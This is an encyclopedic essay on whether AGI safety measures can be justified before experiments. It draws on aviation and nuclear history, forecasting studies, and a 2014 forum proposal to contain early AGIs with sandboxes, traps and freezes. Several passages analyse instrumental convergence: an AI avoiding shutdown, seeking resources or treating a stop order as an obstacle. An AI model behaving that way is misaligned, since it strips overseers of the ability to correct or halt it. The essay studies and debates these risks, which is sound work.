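# Can safety measures for future AI be justified without experiments?

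## The argument that safety must wait for experiments

In debates about how to govern new technology, supporters of the experiment-first argument think that safety measures for a technology are unjustified until somebody has built working designs of it and experimented with them. The argument concerns technologies whose effects people can describe but for which no working design exists yet. The usual example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that could do all human intellectual work at least as well as people do. Opponents answer that with some technologies, the experiment needed to settle the question could itself cause a disaster, so somebody has to judge the danger beforehand. Both sides cite cases from aviation, nuclear weapons and particle colliders, where the record is clearer.

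### An exchange about air traffic

The comments under *How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong from April 2014 or earlier, contain a short version of the dispute. The post predicted that the first AGIs would come out of a huge project like the one that built the atomic bomb, before anyone could guarantee their safety in theory, and that they would at first be too weak to improve themselves without limit. It argued that researchers could therefore learn how to handle stronger systems by keeping the first ones in a closed computing environment, setting traps to catch malicious behaviour, and freezing the machine if its code changed too fast. The post compared a first AGI to the Chicago Pile, the first nuclear reactor, rather than to Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb.

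One reader who liked the post went further and wrote that careful experiment was probably the only way to make real progress on AI safety, because designs that look provably safe on paper tend to fail in ways that the theory left out. The reader compared AI safety researchers to people in the eighteenth century discussing the safety of air traffic. Those people could have imagined flying machines, worked out that the machines would obey Newton's mechanics and the known behaviour of fluids, and probably foreseen some of the dangers. But they knew nothing of internal combustion engines, aluminium, radio or radar, and the reader thought their discussion would have come to nothing.

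The sceptic's opponent replied that humanity can survive a car crash, whereas some failures of AI might leave no survivors. The sceptic doubted this and asked whether such a failure was any more likely than a nuclear test igniting the atmosphere or the Large Hadron Collider creating a black hole. The opponent called those excellent examples, because scientists ruled out both by theory and nobody was crazy enough to check by trying. The sceptic agreed, but said that the scientists already had working designs and knowledge from experiments on smaller ones. The opponent answered that before starting any experiment, people need enough theory to think that this particular experiment is safe.

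These last two points are compatible. The sceptic was talking about where theory gets its facts, and the reply was about what has to come first when the experiment is dangerous. Theory could draw on small experiments and still come before the large, dangerous one. It remains an open question whether anyone can say something useful before there is a design, and whether we can learn enough about the large experiment from small ones.

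Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, popularized a version of the aviation analogy that uses jets instead of air traffic. In a passage in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he likens worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today to worrying about the safety of turbojets in 1920. TechSpot quotes a version set in 1930.

### The argument in four premises

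Nobody in the thread set the view out formally. Put as an argument, it has four premises:

1. Useful safety requirements depend on facts about workable designs.
2. Before such designs exist, nobody can know those facts or the size of the risk.
3. Experiments can supply this knowledge, and nothing else can.
4. Safety measures that people adopt without this knowledge cost more than they are worth.

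If all four are true, safety measures for a hypothetical technology have to wait. A "safety requirement" here means a condition that a design must meet to be safe, whether or not anyone knows it. For example, radar may be a requirement for crowded skies even before anyone has thought of it.

Examples from ordinary engineering support **Premise 1**. Another commenter under *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* pointed out that a nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb chiefly because it lacks certain parts, such as the assembly that squeezes the fuel together. An engineer can only leave out a part after learning what it does. The same commenter mentioned the table saw that stops and retracts its blade when something touches it. Making that saw safer is a very different problem from making an imaginary cutting force field safer. Bieger et al. (2015) make a milder claim about AGI, that concrete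 designs and the chance to study how they behave in complex environments would help safety research. One can accept this and still think that some safety research is possible without them.

LeCun wants at least a "semi credible design" before the discussion starts, which is close to premise 2. In a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he called AI safety an engineering problem that "we haven't even begun to solve" because we lack a good design for a superintelligent system. Yet a few sentences later he proposed a solution, which was to build the system so that it cannot produce an output that violates certain hard-wired objectives. This is a possible safety requirement for a machine that nobody has designed. LeCun could answer that it is a first sketch of the design, but that would mean we can reason about safety from a sketch, which makes premise 2 weaker than it sounded.

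Much also depends on what kind of knowledge is missing. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of how governments handled a century of hazards, separates three conditions that people loosely call "uncertainty". Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as they have since 1965 with asbestos and lung disease. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but not the probabilities. The agency's example is antibiotics in animal feed, which can make bacteria in humans resistant. Under ignorance, they don't even know all the possible outcomes. Before 1974, nobody expected chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, to damage the ozone layer. A substance can move from one condition to another. For one cancer, mesothelioma, the agency classes asbestos under ignorance until 1959.

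The sceptic's eighteenth-century debaters were ignorant of a great deal, but the sceptic granted that they could have foreseen some of the dangers. They were uncertain about those dangers rather than ignorant of them. People today are uncertain in the same way about an AI escaping human control, because they have described that outcome but disagree wildly about its probability. There may also be outcomes that nobody has thought of.

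One participant in the thread argued that when the size of a risk is unknown, "Low confidence means stronger safety requirements". The participant imagined a plan for a particle accelerator of unprecedented power, which some experts expect to destroy the Earth and others do not, while everyone agrees that physicists understand such energies very poorly. An opponent conceded that it should not be built, but refused to extend the point to AI, where the probability seemed too low and the evidence too "brittle". The opponent contrasted a 0.001 probability that an asteroid would strike the Earth, based on hard facts from astronomers' tracking, with a 50 percent probability of extinction by AI, based on inference alone. The two agreed about the accelerator but disagreed about how much evidence a danger needs before it deserves attention, and no experiment on accelerators or AI would settle that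 disagreement.

OpenAI has adopted a weaker version of **premise 3** as company policy. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which Fortune (2025) covered that March, describes "iterative deployment": the company releases a system, learns from how people use it, and improves its safeguards on that evidence. The policy makes most sense if AI improves in steps, so that each system resembles the one before. OpenAI writes that it held back its GPT-2 model at first because it then expected a sudden jump instead. (Miles Brundage, formerly its head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting its own history.) The policy is weaker than premise 3 because OpenAI wants to learn from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles", which leaves room for theory, and because it thinks the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised. OpenAI also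 admits that lessons from earlier models are "not definitive" for later ones.

A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligent AI, replied to OpenAI in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. The reply takes OpenAI to mean that only building ever stronger models yields evidence worth having. That overstates what OpenAI wrote, but its objection still works against premise 3 as stated above. Theories rest on past observations, and people can use them to predict the result of an experiment they have not run. If they predict that the experiment will probably kill everyone, "scientific honor" does not oblige anyone to run it. The reply would put the burden of proof on the company that wants to build the system.

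Premise 3 implicitly assumes that someone will be around to learn from the result. LeCun makes this assumption openly when he says that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but "will not wipe out humanity". TIME's editors added a note to his account of how airliners became safe, pointing out that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error. Those deaths were terrible, but the world could carry on after them. LeCun may be right that errors with AI will do similarly limited harm. But that is a judgment about the size of the risk, which according to premise 2 nobody can make before a design exists. A supporter of the argument therefore cannot use premise 2 to dismiss the pessimists and then offer this reassurance.

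**Premise 4** is about cost, and its best-known defender is the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Wildavsky and Wildavsky's *Risk and Safety* contrasts two strategies. Anticipation means preventing harm in advance. This requires knowing what the harm will be, how probable it is and which remedy works, which the Wildavskys think is often impossible. Resilience means building up wealth, knowledge and organisation, and using them to recover from harms that nobody foresaw. On this view, a rule that slows growth can make people less safe, because richer people live longer. The Wildavskys quote an estimate by Peter Huber that a 15 percent rise in income does about as much for a 45-year-old factory worker's safety as removing every hazard from the factory.

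A similar complaint in the debate about AI is that people who guard against one vivid story neglect ordinary safety. A commenter in the LessWrong thread called such stories "movie plot threats", a term borrowed from the security writer Bruce Schneier. The result may be a rule that imposes costs without creating any real safety requirement. The Wildavskys' case is strong for the hazards they mostly discuss, such as chemicals and accidents at work, which do damage a little at a time. It is much weaker for a harm so large that nobody recovers from it.

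### Four kinds of safety measure

A safety measure is anything people do to lower a risk. It can be a design rule, a limit on an activity, a duty to test or report, or a pause. These measures require different amounts of knowledge, so the experiment-first argument could succeed against design rules but fail against reporting duties. Early air law included most of these measures, and it began sooner than the analogy suggests. *An Historical Survey of International Air Law before the Second World War* (Sand, de Sousa Freitas and Pratt) reports that a Paris police official named Lenoir banned balloon flights without a special permit from 23 April 1784. The Montgolfier brothers' hot-air balloon had first flown only a year before.

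Lenoir's order limited an activity. It does not refute the sceptic, since working balloons existed by then. But Lenoir could demand a permit without knowing how an aircraft engine or a radio would work, and much of what the sceptic's debaters lacked would have made no difference to the order.

In 1819 Count d'Angles, the police prefect for the Paris region, required balloons to carry parachutes. Design rules like this are the measures most vulnerable to premise 1, because whoever writes them has to know what the craft can carry and whether the device works. The same regulation banned aeronautic experiments during the harvest, presumably to protect the crops, and it was enough for that rule to know that balloons come down in fields.

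The nearest thing to a pause came in 1899, when the powers at the first Hague peace conference agreed to a five-year ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". Nobody had flown an aeroplane when the diplomats signed the agreement, but it covered aeroplanes when the Wright brothers first flew in 1903 because it described the weapon by what it would do. Ignorance of a technology's design is therefore a poor objection to a pause. A better objection is that a general pause delays a technology's benefits along with its dangers, so whoever proposes one needs some idea of how large the danger is.

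The experiment-first argument is almost an argument for a duty to test or report, because a government that makes developers test their systems and report accidents is collecting the knowledge that the sceptic says is missing. These are evidence-seeking measures, meaning that their main purpose is to find out how large a risk is. Someone who accepts premises 1 to 3 has a reason to want them as soon as there is anything to test, although a badly chosen test can still waste money or give false comfort.

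### What is still hypothetical about AI

Governments face the same choice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that do nothing or do harm. If they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm first. Supporters of the experiment-first argument in effect deny that this is a dilemma, because premise 4 implies that acting early is always the worse choice.

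The argument is already out of date for much of AI. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision, are in wide use in December 2026, and developers test them daily. In February, Bengio and colleagues estimated that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. Agents now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anyone who wants to know how these systems fail can test them, although it is hard to do well.

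No one has yet built a system that surpasses people at everything and that nobody could stop if it went wrong. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They write that the evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

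People in the field disagree about whether today's agents are early designs of that later system. OpenAI regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If so, researchers are already experimenting on the smaller designs, which is what the sceptic asked for in 2014. LeCun told TIME in 2023 that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were an "off-ramp" from the road to truly intelligent machines. If he is right, no one has the working design yet, and experiments on current models may reveal little about the machine that people fear.

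## What can be predicted about a technology before it is invented

If LeCun is right that nobody yet has a design for the machine that people fear, any claim about its safety is a forecast. Premises 1 and 2 of the experiment-first argument together imply that such forecasts cannot yield useful safety requirements. Philosophers have a serious argument for something like premise 2, though they developed it to settle a dispute about history.

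### Why nobody can foresee new knowledge

Karl Popper was attacking historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which we can work out its future. Marx's forecast that capitalism must break down into socialism is the standard example. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, takes the argument from Popper's own summary, which has five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on history.
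2. Rational or scientific methods cannot tell us how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no science of history that works as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism fails, because it aims at such a science.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper thought this step convincing on its own, because we cannot know today what we will only learn tomorrow. McDonough illustrates it with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. He reasoned from the farming of his day and could not have known what later generations would learn about growing food.

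The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in 1981 that predicting an invention in full requires describing it in full, which already amounts to inventing it. He gave an example that he credited to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and another asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the next ten years because it has just been invented.

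In *Against Bayesianism*, the physicist David Deutsch, a follower of Popper, gives Walker a historical example. Somebody forecasting energy supplies in 1900 could not have included nuclear power, since physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could yield useful energy. Deutsch adds that even a forecaster who knew nuclear power was coming might have wrongly concluded that it would replace fossil fuels by the middle of the century and that the climate would not warm. That forecast would have left out the environmental movement, which turned many people against nuclear power.

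This argument is sound, but Popper limited it almost as soon as he had stated it. McDonough reports that he accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under specified conditions. He was ruling out forecasts of where history as a whole is heading. Most safety measures need only conditional predictions. For example, someone can propose a rule for flying machines without knowing whether or when people will fly, as long as they know that if people fly, some will fall.

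Deutsch similarly separates prediction from prophecy. A legitimate prediction rests on a good explanation, one whose rivals have failed under criticism, and a prophecy does not. He admires a passage in Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, from about 1870, when it was still unclear whether there was land at the South Pole. Verne reasoned that there had to be a continent there, because icebergs come from glaciers, glaciers form on land, and the far south has many more icebergs than the far north. This gave him good reason to think the continent existed, though he could not have used it to work out the shape of the coastline.

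MacIntyre's forecaster could have made a less specific but still useful prediction, that somebody would find a way for one person to move a load that now takes six people to drag. Making this prediction does not require inventing the wheel, yet a careful listener could infer a danger from what the device would do, because a load so easy to move would be hard to stop on a hill.

The experiment-first argument is about technologies that people can already describe. Popper, MacIntyre and Deutsch are most persuasive about technologies that nobody has thought of, and nobody proposes safety rules for those. If they are right that we cannot predict future knowledge, we also cannot predict that engineers will learn how to make a dangerous machine safe before somebody builds it.

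### Flying machines in 1780

The LessWrong sceptic's eighteenth-century debaters make a good test. In 1780, three years before the Montgolfiers' balloon flew, they would have had Newton's mechanics and plenty of experience with ships.

| Danger | Could they have derived it in 1780? | Rule it would have supported |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Yes, from the law of falling bodies | Carry something that slows a fall; keep away from crowds |
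| Collisions | Yes, from shipping | Agree on who gives way |
| Weather | Yes, from shipping | Stay on the ground in storms |
| Use in war | Yes, because walls do not stop an enemy overhead | A treaty against attacks from the air |
| Metal fatigue | No | Inspect metal parts and replace them after a set number of flights |
| Icing | Only in part | Clear the wings before take-off |
| Radio failure | No | A fixed procedure for pilots who lose contact |

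The debaters could even have calculated the speed of a fall. If we ignore air resistance, a body dropped from height *h* lands at speed *v* = √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. From 100 metres, this is about 44 metres per second, or 160 kilometres an hour. The formula does not depend on the aircraft's design. So people in 1780 could have known that aircraft need some protection against falling, but not whether it should be a parachute, a spare engine or a wing that glides.

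The Italian Jesuit Francesco Lana de Terzi correctly predicted bombing from the air in 1670, long before anyone had built a working aircraft. He described an airship hanging from copper globes with the air pumped out. It would never have worked, because globes thin enough to float would collapse under the pressure of the air outside. But Lana saw that the crew of such a ship could drop fire and bombs on ships, houses and cities, and he thought God would not permit it for that reason.

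Benjamin Franklin came to a similar view soon after the first balloon flights, in a letter reprinted in the Modern History Sourcebook. He wrote that no ruler could afford to cover a whole country with troops to guard against ten thousand soldiers coming down from the clouds. Franklin had seen balloons by then, but his reasoning used almost nothing about how they worked. Armies did eventually land soldiers from the air, though they used aeroplanes.

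The last three rows of the table support the sceptic less than they seem to. Metal fatigue, the growth of cracks in metal under repeated strain, brought down two Comet airliners in 1954. Nobody in 1780 knew about it, but engineers learned of it in the nineteenth century from broken railway axles, decades before the Wright brothers flew. By 1900, someone could have warned of fatigue in aeroplanes without having an aeroplane, just by guessing that they would have metal parts under repeated strain.

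Icing was only partly predictable before aircraft existed. Anyone who had climbed a mountain knew that high air is cold, but nobody yet understood how a wing produces lift, so nobody could know that a thin layer of ice might ruin it. Radio failure is the sceptic's strongest example, because people cannot warn about the breakdown of a device they have never imagined. Even so, sailors already used signals, and a sailor might have guessed that air crews would need them too and that signals sometimes fail.

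A table like this has the benefit of hindsight. The debaters would also have thought of dangers that turned out to be minor or imaginary, and some of those would have sounded just as reasonable. In 1783 people worried about what the upper air might do to a living body, so the Montgolfiers sent up a sheep, a duck and a cockerel before a person flew. The animals survived. The sceptic would have recommended this experiment, which removed a false alarm at little risk because the worst result was three dead animals.

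### Szilard's chain reaction

A real forecast is a harder test because the forecaster does not know the outcome. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, who knew more about the atomic nucleus than almost anyone, had dismissed industrial-scale atomic energy as "moonshine". *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968) recounts that Szilard thought of a way to produce it while crossing a London street.

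Neutrons, which physicists discovered in 1932, have no electric charge, so they can enter an atomic nucleus easily. In 1933, Szilard imagined an element that gives off two neutrons whenever it absorbs one. Each of the two could set off another release, so the number of neutrons would double at each step and reach about 10²⁴ after 80 steps. In a small lump of the element, too many neutrons would escape through the surface and the process would die out. The process would sustain itself only above a certain mass, which Szilard called the critical mass.

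Leo Szilard knew what a nuclear chain reaction might lead to, because he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, written in 1913, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

Szilard had no evidence that any element could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. His favourite candidate was beryllium, which seemed heavy enough to break apart when a neutron struck it. It seemed so only because the published mass of helium was wrong, as the physicist Hans Bethe later discovered. The historian Alex Wellerstein examined Szilard's patent on his blog, Restricted Data, and found that the main idea was good but many of the details were wrong. In one scheme, carbon and beryllium pass neutrons back and forth by means of a double neutron, a particle nobody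 had observed, and the number of neutrons would not have grown. In another, beryllium does release two neutrons for each one that strikes it, but the reaction uses up energy. Szilard expected nuclei to lose a particle or two and never considered that one might split into two large pieces. An early version of the patent named uranium and thorium as possible fuels, but he later removed that passage.

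Wellerstein concludes that Szilard's patent described neither a bomb nor really a reactor, and that physicists in 1934 had good reason to ignore it. One of his readers objected that Rutherford himself had proposed double neutrons in 1920, so Szilard was hardly a crank for using them. Wellerstein replied that patenting a process that needs a particle is different from speculating about the particle.

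In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard's patent amounted to a conditional claim: if some nuclear process takes in one neutron and gives out more than one, people could use it to build a chain reaction that releases a lot of energy. The claim was true, but Szilard was guessing that such a process existed, and for five years that looked less and less likely. In December 1938, after another candidate had failed, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That same month, chemists in Berlin found that uranium nuclei split when they absorb neutrons. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his letter. In March he and Walter Zinn borrowed a laboratory at Columbia University, rented a gram of radium and confirmed in one afternoon that splitting uranium gives off neutrons.

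MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a longer study by Katja Grace, credits Szilard with correctly foreseeing that people could set off a chain reaction, that a weapon based on one could have thousands of times the force of any earlier bomb, and that such weapons might matter greatly in the conflict with Germany. His patent neither hid the idea nor interested the military, and Grace could not establish which of the two he had intended.

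For premise 1, the important part of the forecast is the critical mass. From 1934 Szilard could have stated, without a design, that safety requires keeping the material in any chain-reacting device below the critical amount until you want the reaction. People who handle uranium and plutonium still follow that rule. But he could not have said which material or how much of it, so nobody could apply the rule until experiments had established both.

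Keeping research secret required much less knowledge, but the physicists disagreed about how to act on a guess. Early in 1939, Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility. When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by that, Fermi said 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent was not remote if it could kill them. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi, this meant playing down the possibility, while to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

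Szilard is famous because the element his prediction depended on was later found. Wellerstein suggests that a visionary may simply be "a crank who later turns out to be correct". Nobody keeps a list of the equally clever conditional predictions from the 1930s that came to nothing, so we can learn little from this one success about how often such predictions succeed.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the timing problem in 1980. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they do not know its effects well enough to say what to change. Once the effects are obvious, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

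Szilard faced both halves of the dilemma. In 1934 hardly anyone else was interested in the chain reaction, so he could keep it secret more or less alone but could not raise money to investigate it. By the spring of 1939 he had good evidence, and according to Wellerstein he persuaded American, British and Danish physicists not to publish on chain reactions. But Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. MIRI writes that Joliot-Curie's paper led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

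The experiment-first argument accounts for the early ignorance but not for the later loss of control. A supporter could answer that the dilemma does not settle when to make rules, because an early rule based on ignorance may be as bad as a late one. The dilemma also has exceptions. Lana foresaw bombing more than a century before the first balloon, and governments regained control very late in 1987, when they agreed to cut back chlorofluorocarbons, on which whole industries had come to depend. In a paper on teaching engineering ethics, van Grunsven describes a common compromise. Since it is nearly impossible to predict all the consequences of a technology, engineers should try to anticipate them instead, which roughly means thinking through several plausible ones.

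### When "if" turns into "when"

People who reason about what would follow if something were possible tend to forget that it may not be. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) criticised this mistake in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. A writer begins with something that might be possible, and by the end of the sentence treats it as coming and demands action now. Nordmann's clearest example is ageing. If we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. Some enthusiasts drop the condition and conclude that anyone who doubts the research today is already an accomplice.

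Nordmann has three complaints about this habit. It reaches its conclusion by sleight of hand. It diverts scarce ethical attention to incredible futures from present technologies that need it. And some of the questions it raises make no sense, because they require us to judge a kind of human being we cannot properly imagine. He prefers the way people talk about rising seas. When they hear that the Netherlands will be under water if warming continues, they focus on the "if" and ask whether warming will continue and whether anyone can stop it. He also warns against confusing what the laws of nature allow with what people can build.

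The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied a year later that the concern about speculation is a distraction. If ethicists discussed only present or likely technologies, scientists would have no ethical guidance about what to pursue next, and some of the most important projects in ethics would have to stop. Roache argued that ethicists should focus on how much good or harm is at stake. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for an unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough.

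This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban speculation, but Nordmann does not quite want that. He calls the full conditional about ageing legitimate and objects to the shortened one. Roache's comparison of costs and benefits also needs some idea of how likely the outcome is, and that is lost when "if" becomes "when". So anyone who argues from a hypothetical machine has to keep stating how probable the machine is. This can be hard to judge, as one of Nordmann's own examples shows. In 2007 he listed as overhasty the claim that growing machine agency would require changes to criminal law. The "if" in that claim has at least partly come true with the spread of AI agents, while the "if" in the claim about ageing has not. A reader in 2007 could not have told from the wording of the two claims which "if" was more likely to come true.

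### Does it matter how a goal-directed AI works?

The best-known argument for the danger of advanced AI is also a conditional. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set it out in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later called its central idea "instrumental convergence". If a capable system pursues almost any goal, whether curing a disease or making paperclips, it will tend to seek resources such as money and computing power and to avoid being switched off, because doing so makes it more likely to succeed.

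Suppose, as a toy example, that a system can either let itself be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We know nothing about its goal, so we treat each of the four outcomes as equally likely to be the one it values most. The probability that it prefers to stay on is then three in four. With *n* outcomes open to a system that stays on, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches 1 as *n* grows. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general theorems along these lines.

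Supporters can say that this, like the danger of falling, does not depend on design. It follows from what the system does, whether the system is a neural network or something nobody has invented yet.

Critics answer that "goal-directed" is an assumption about the design. Unlike a flying machine, which leaves the ground by definition, an AGI need not have a lasting goal of its own. It might answer questions, or finish a task and stop. A system whose only goal is to finish today's task has little use for wealth next year. The critics also doubt that all goals are equally likely. Developers do not choose goals at random, and training could favour systems that accept being switched off. LeCun similarly hopes to hard-wire objectives that a system cannot violate.

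Supporters reply that customers want systems that finish long jobs and find ways around obstacles, and that such a system might come to treat an order to stop as another obstacle. This is plausible, but it depends on what developers will build and what training will produce. The original argument was supposed to work without such facts about designs.

The prediction that an AI with lasting, open-ended goals would tend to seek power holds for any design, but whether an AI has such goals depends on its design. Szilard's chain reaction similarly depended on finding an element that gives off two neutrons for each one it absorbs. The prediction also leaves open how strong the tendency would be. A chess program, for example, would win more games on a faster computer, but no move in chess lets it buy one. The prediction is enough to support limits on an AI's access to money, computers and the controls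 of its own off switch, because those limits make sense whatever its design, but it is not enough to determine how a developer should train one. Szilard could test an element in an afternoon with a gram of radium, while researchers who look for power-seeking in today's AI have no test nearly as clean.

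## Probabilities for an event without precedent

Fermi guessed that there was a 10 percent chance of a chain reaction in uranium, and an experiment settled the question within months. People who estimate the probability of human extinction by AI are also guessing, but no harmless experiment will show who was right. The second half of premise 2, that nobody can know the size of the risk in advance, is about guesses like these.

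In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail for this view of AI. They don't object to people making such forecasts, only to governments acting on them. Their reason is partly political. They think a state that restricts what people do, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes those people an explanation, and that a number without a method behind it isn't one.

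### Past cases, theory and judgment

Most estimates of risk rest on a reference class, a set of similar past cases. To estimate how likely a driver is to crash, an insurer looks at other drivers in the same city, and a different choice of drivers might change the estimate by 20 percent. Political forecasters use looser reference classes. No country had left the euro by 2015, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could still count as one more failed negotiation, or as one more state leaving an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction by AI is too unlike anything in the past for this method to work. People have proposed extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but we can't learn from any of them whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

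Even plentiful data may not help if they stop far short of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal took a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular curve, and extended the curve to the whole human population. This gave a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists would wipe out humanity in the next 50 years. The blogger advises readers not to take this estimate seriously. The death tolls in the data span three orders of magnitude and the extension adds another seven, so a slight bend in the curve could make the answer a thousand times smaller.

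Theory can sometimes supply a probability for an event that has no precedent. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts depends on their energy, so they can estimate how often a huge one should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. Narayanan and Kapoor accept these estimates because they concern a purely physical system. The future of AI depends on inventions and the actions of governments, which nobody has equations to predict.

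A common substitute is to split the danger into steps, guess a probability for each and multiply. Hadshar lists one such estimate, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He gave 65 percent to powerful, goal-pursuing AI becoming feasible by 2070 and 80 percent to there being strong incentives to build it. He then gave 40 percent to safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and 65 percent to some of these systems seeking power in ways that do, say, over a trillion dollars of damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The product is about 14 percent, but it would be 6 percent if every figure were ten points lower and 25 percent if every figure were ten points higher.

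Forecasters can also miss ways that steps depend on one another. titotal recalls that in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each of six stages of the Republican nomination, or about 2 percent overall, and Trump won the nomination. A candidate strong enough to survive one stage probably had a better than 50 percent chance of surviving the next.

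### The tournament of 2022

If neither past cases nor theory can provide a probability, we have to rely on the judgment of people who have thought hard about the question. The Forecasting Research Institute collected such judgments from June to October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, who had unusually good records of predicting mostly political and economic events, and 80 experts on various threats to humanity, about 30 of them on AI. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to change each other's minds, with prizes for good arguments.

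Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to reward participants for accuracy. For questions beyond 2030, the organisers therefore rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, which is called reciprocal scoring. The method relies on the assumption that the easiest way to guess what other careful people will conclude is to work out the truth.

These were the median forecasts for AI. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

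| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The medians for extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of eight, and the individual estimates vary much more. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to see on the organisers' graph. They also read the participants' written reasons and found ordinary speculation, for example that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

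Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. The organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), write in their journal article *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this is hard to reconcile with participants weighing evidence impartially. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because the right answer would not be known soon enough to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

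The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people chosen for their strong disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that over eight weeks the worried group lowered its probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics raised theirs from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, and both gave powerful AI about a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried group from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. In effect they had chosen different reference classes, and after eight weeks of discussion they still had no way to decide between them.

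The wording of a question may matter more than who answers it. titotal quotes a survey in which the institute asked college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause. Their median answer was 5 percent. The institute later showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. The two medians differ by a factor of 750,000, which is too much for the answers to reflect settled beliefs about extinction. The respondents were members of the general public, and experts' answers may be steadier.

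The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a newer round, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10 percent if it progresses so rapidly that it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The closer comparison is with the earlier 12 percent for catastrophe, though that came from a different panel and did not assume any particular speed of progress. The 3 percent from 2022 is not comparable because it was for extinction.

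### Can a track record show who is right?

People often trust a forecaster who has been right before, even one who cannot fully explain a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record of forecasting elections is little evidence that someone can forecast extinction. They also give a mathematical argument that we cannot tell from a forecaster's record whether they exaggerate rare dangers.

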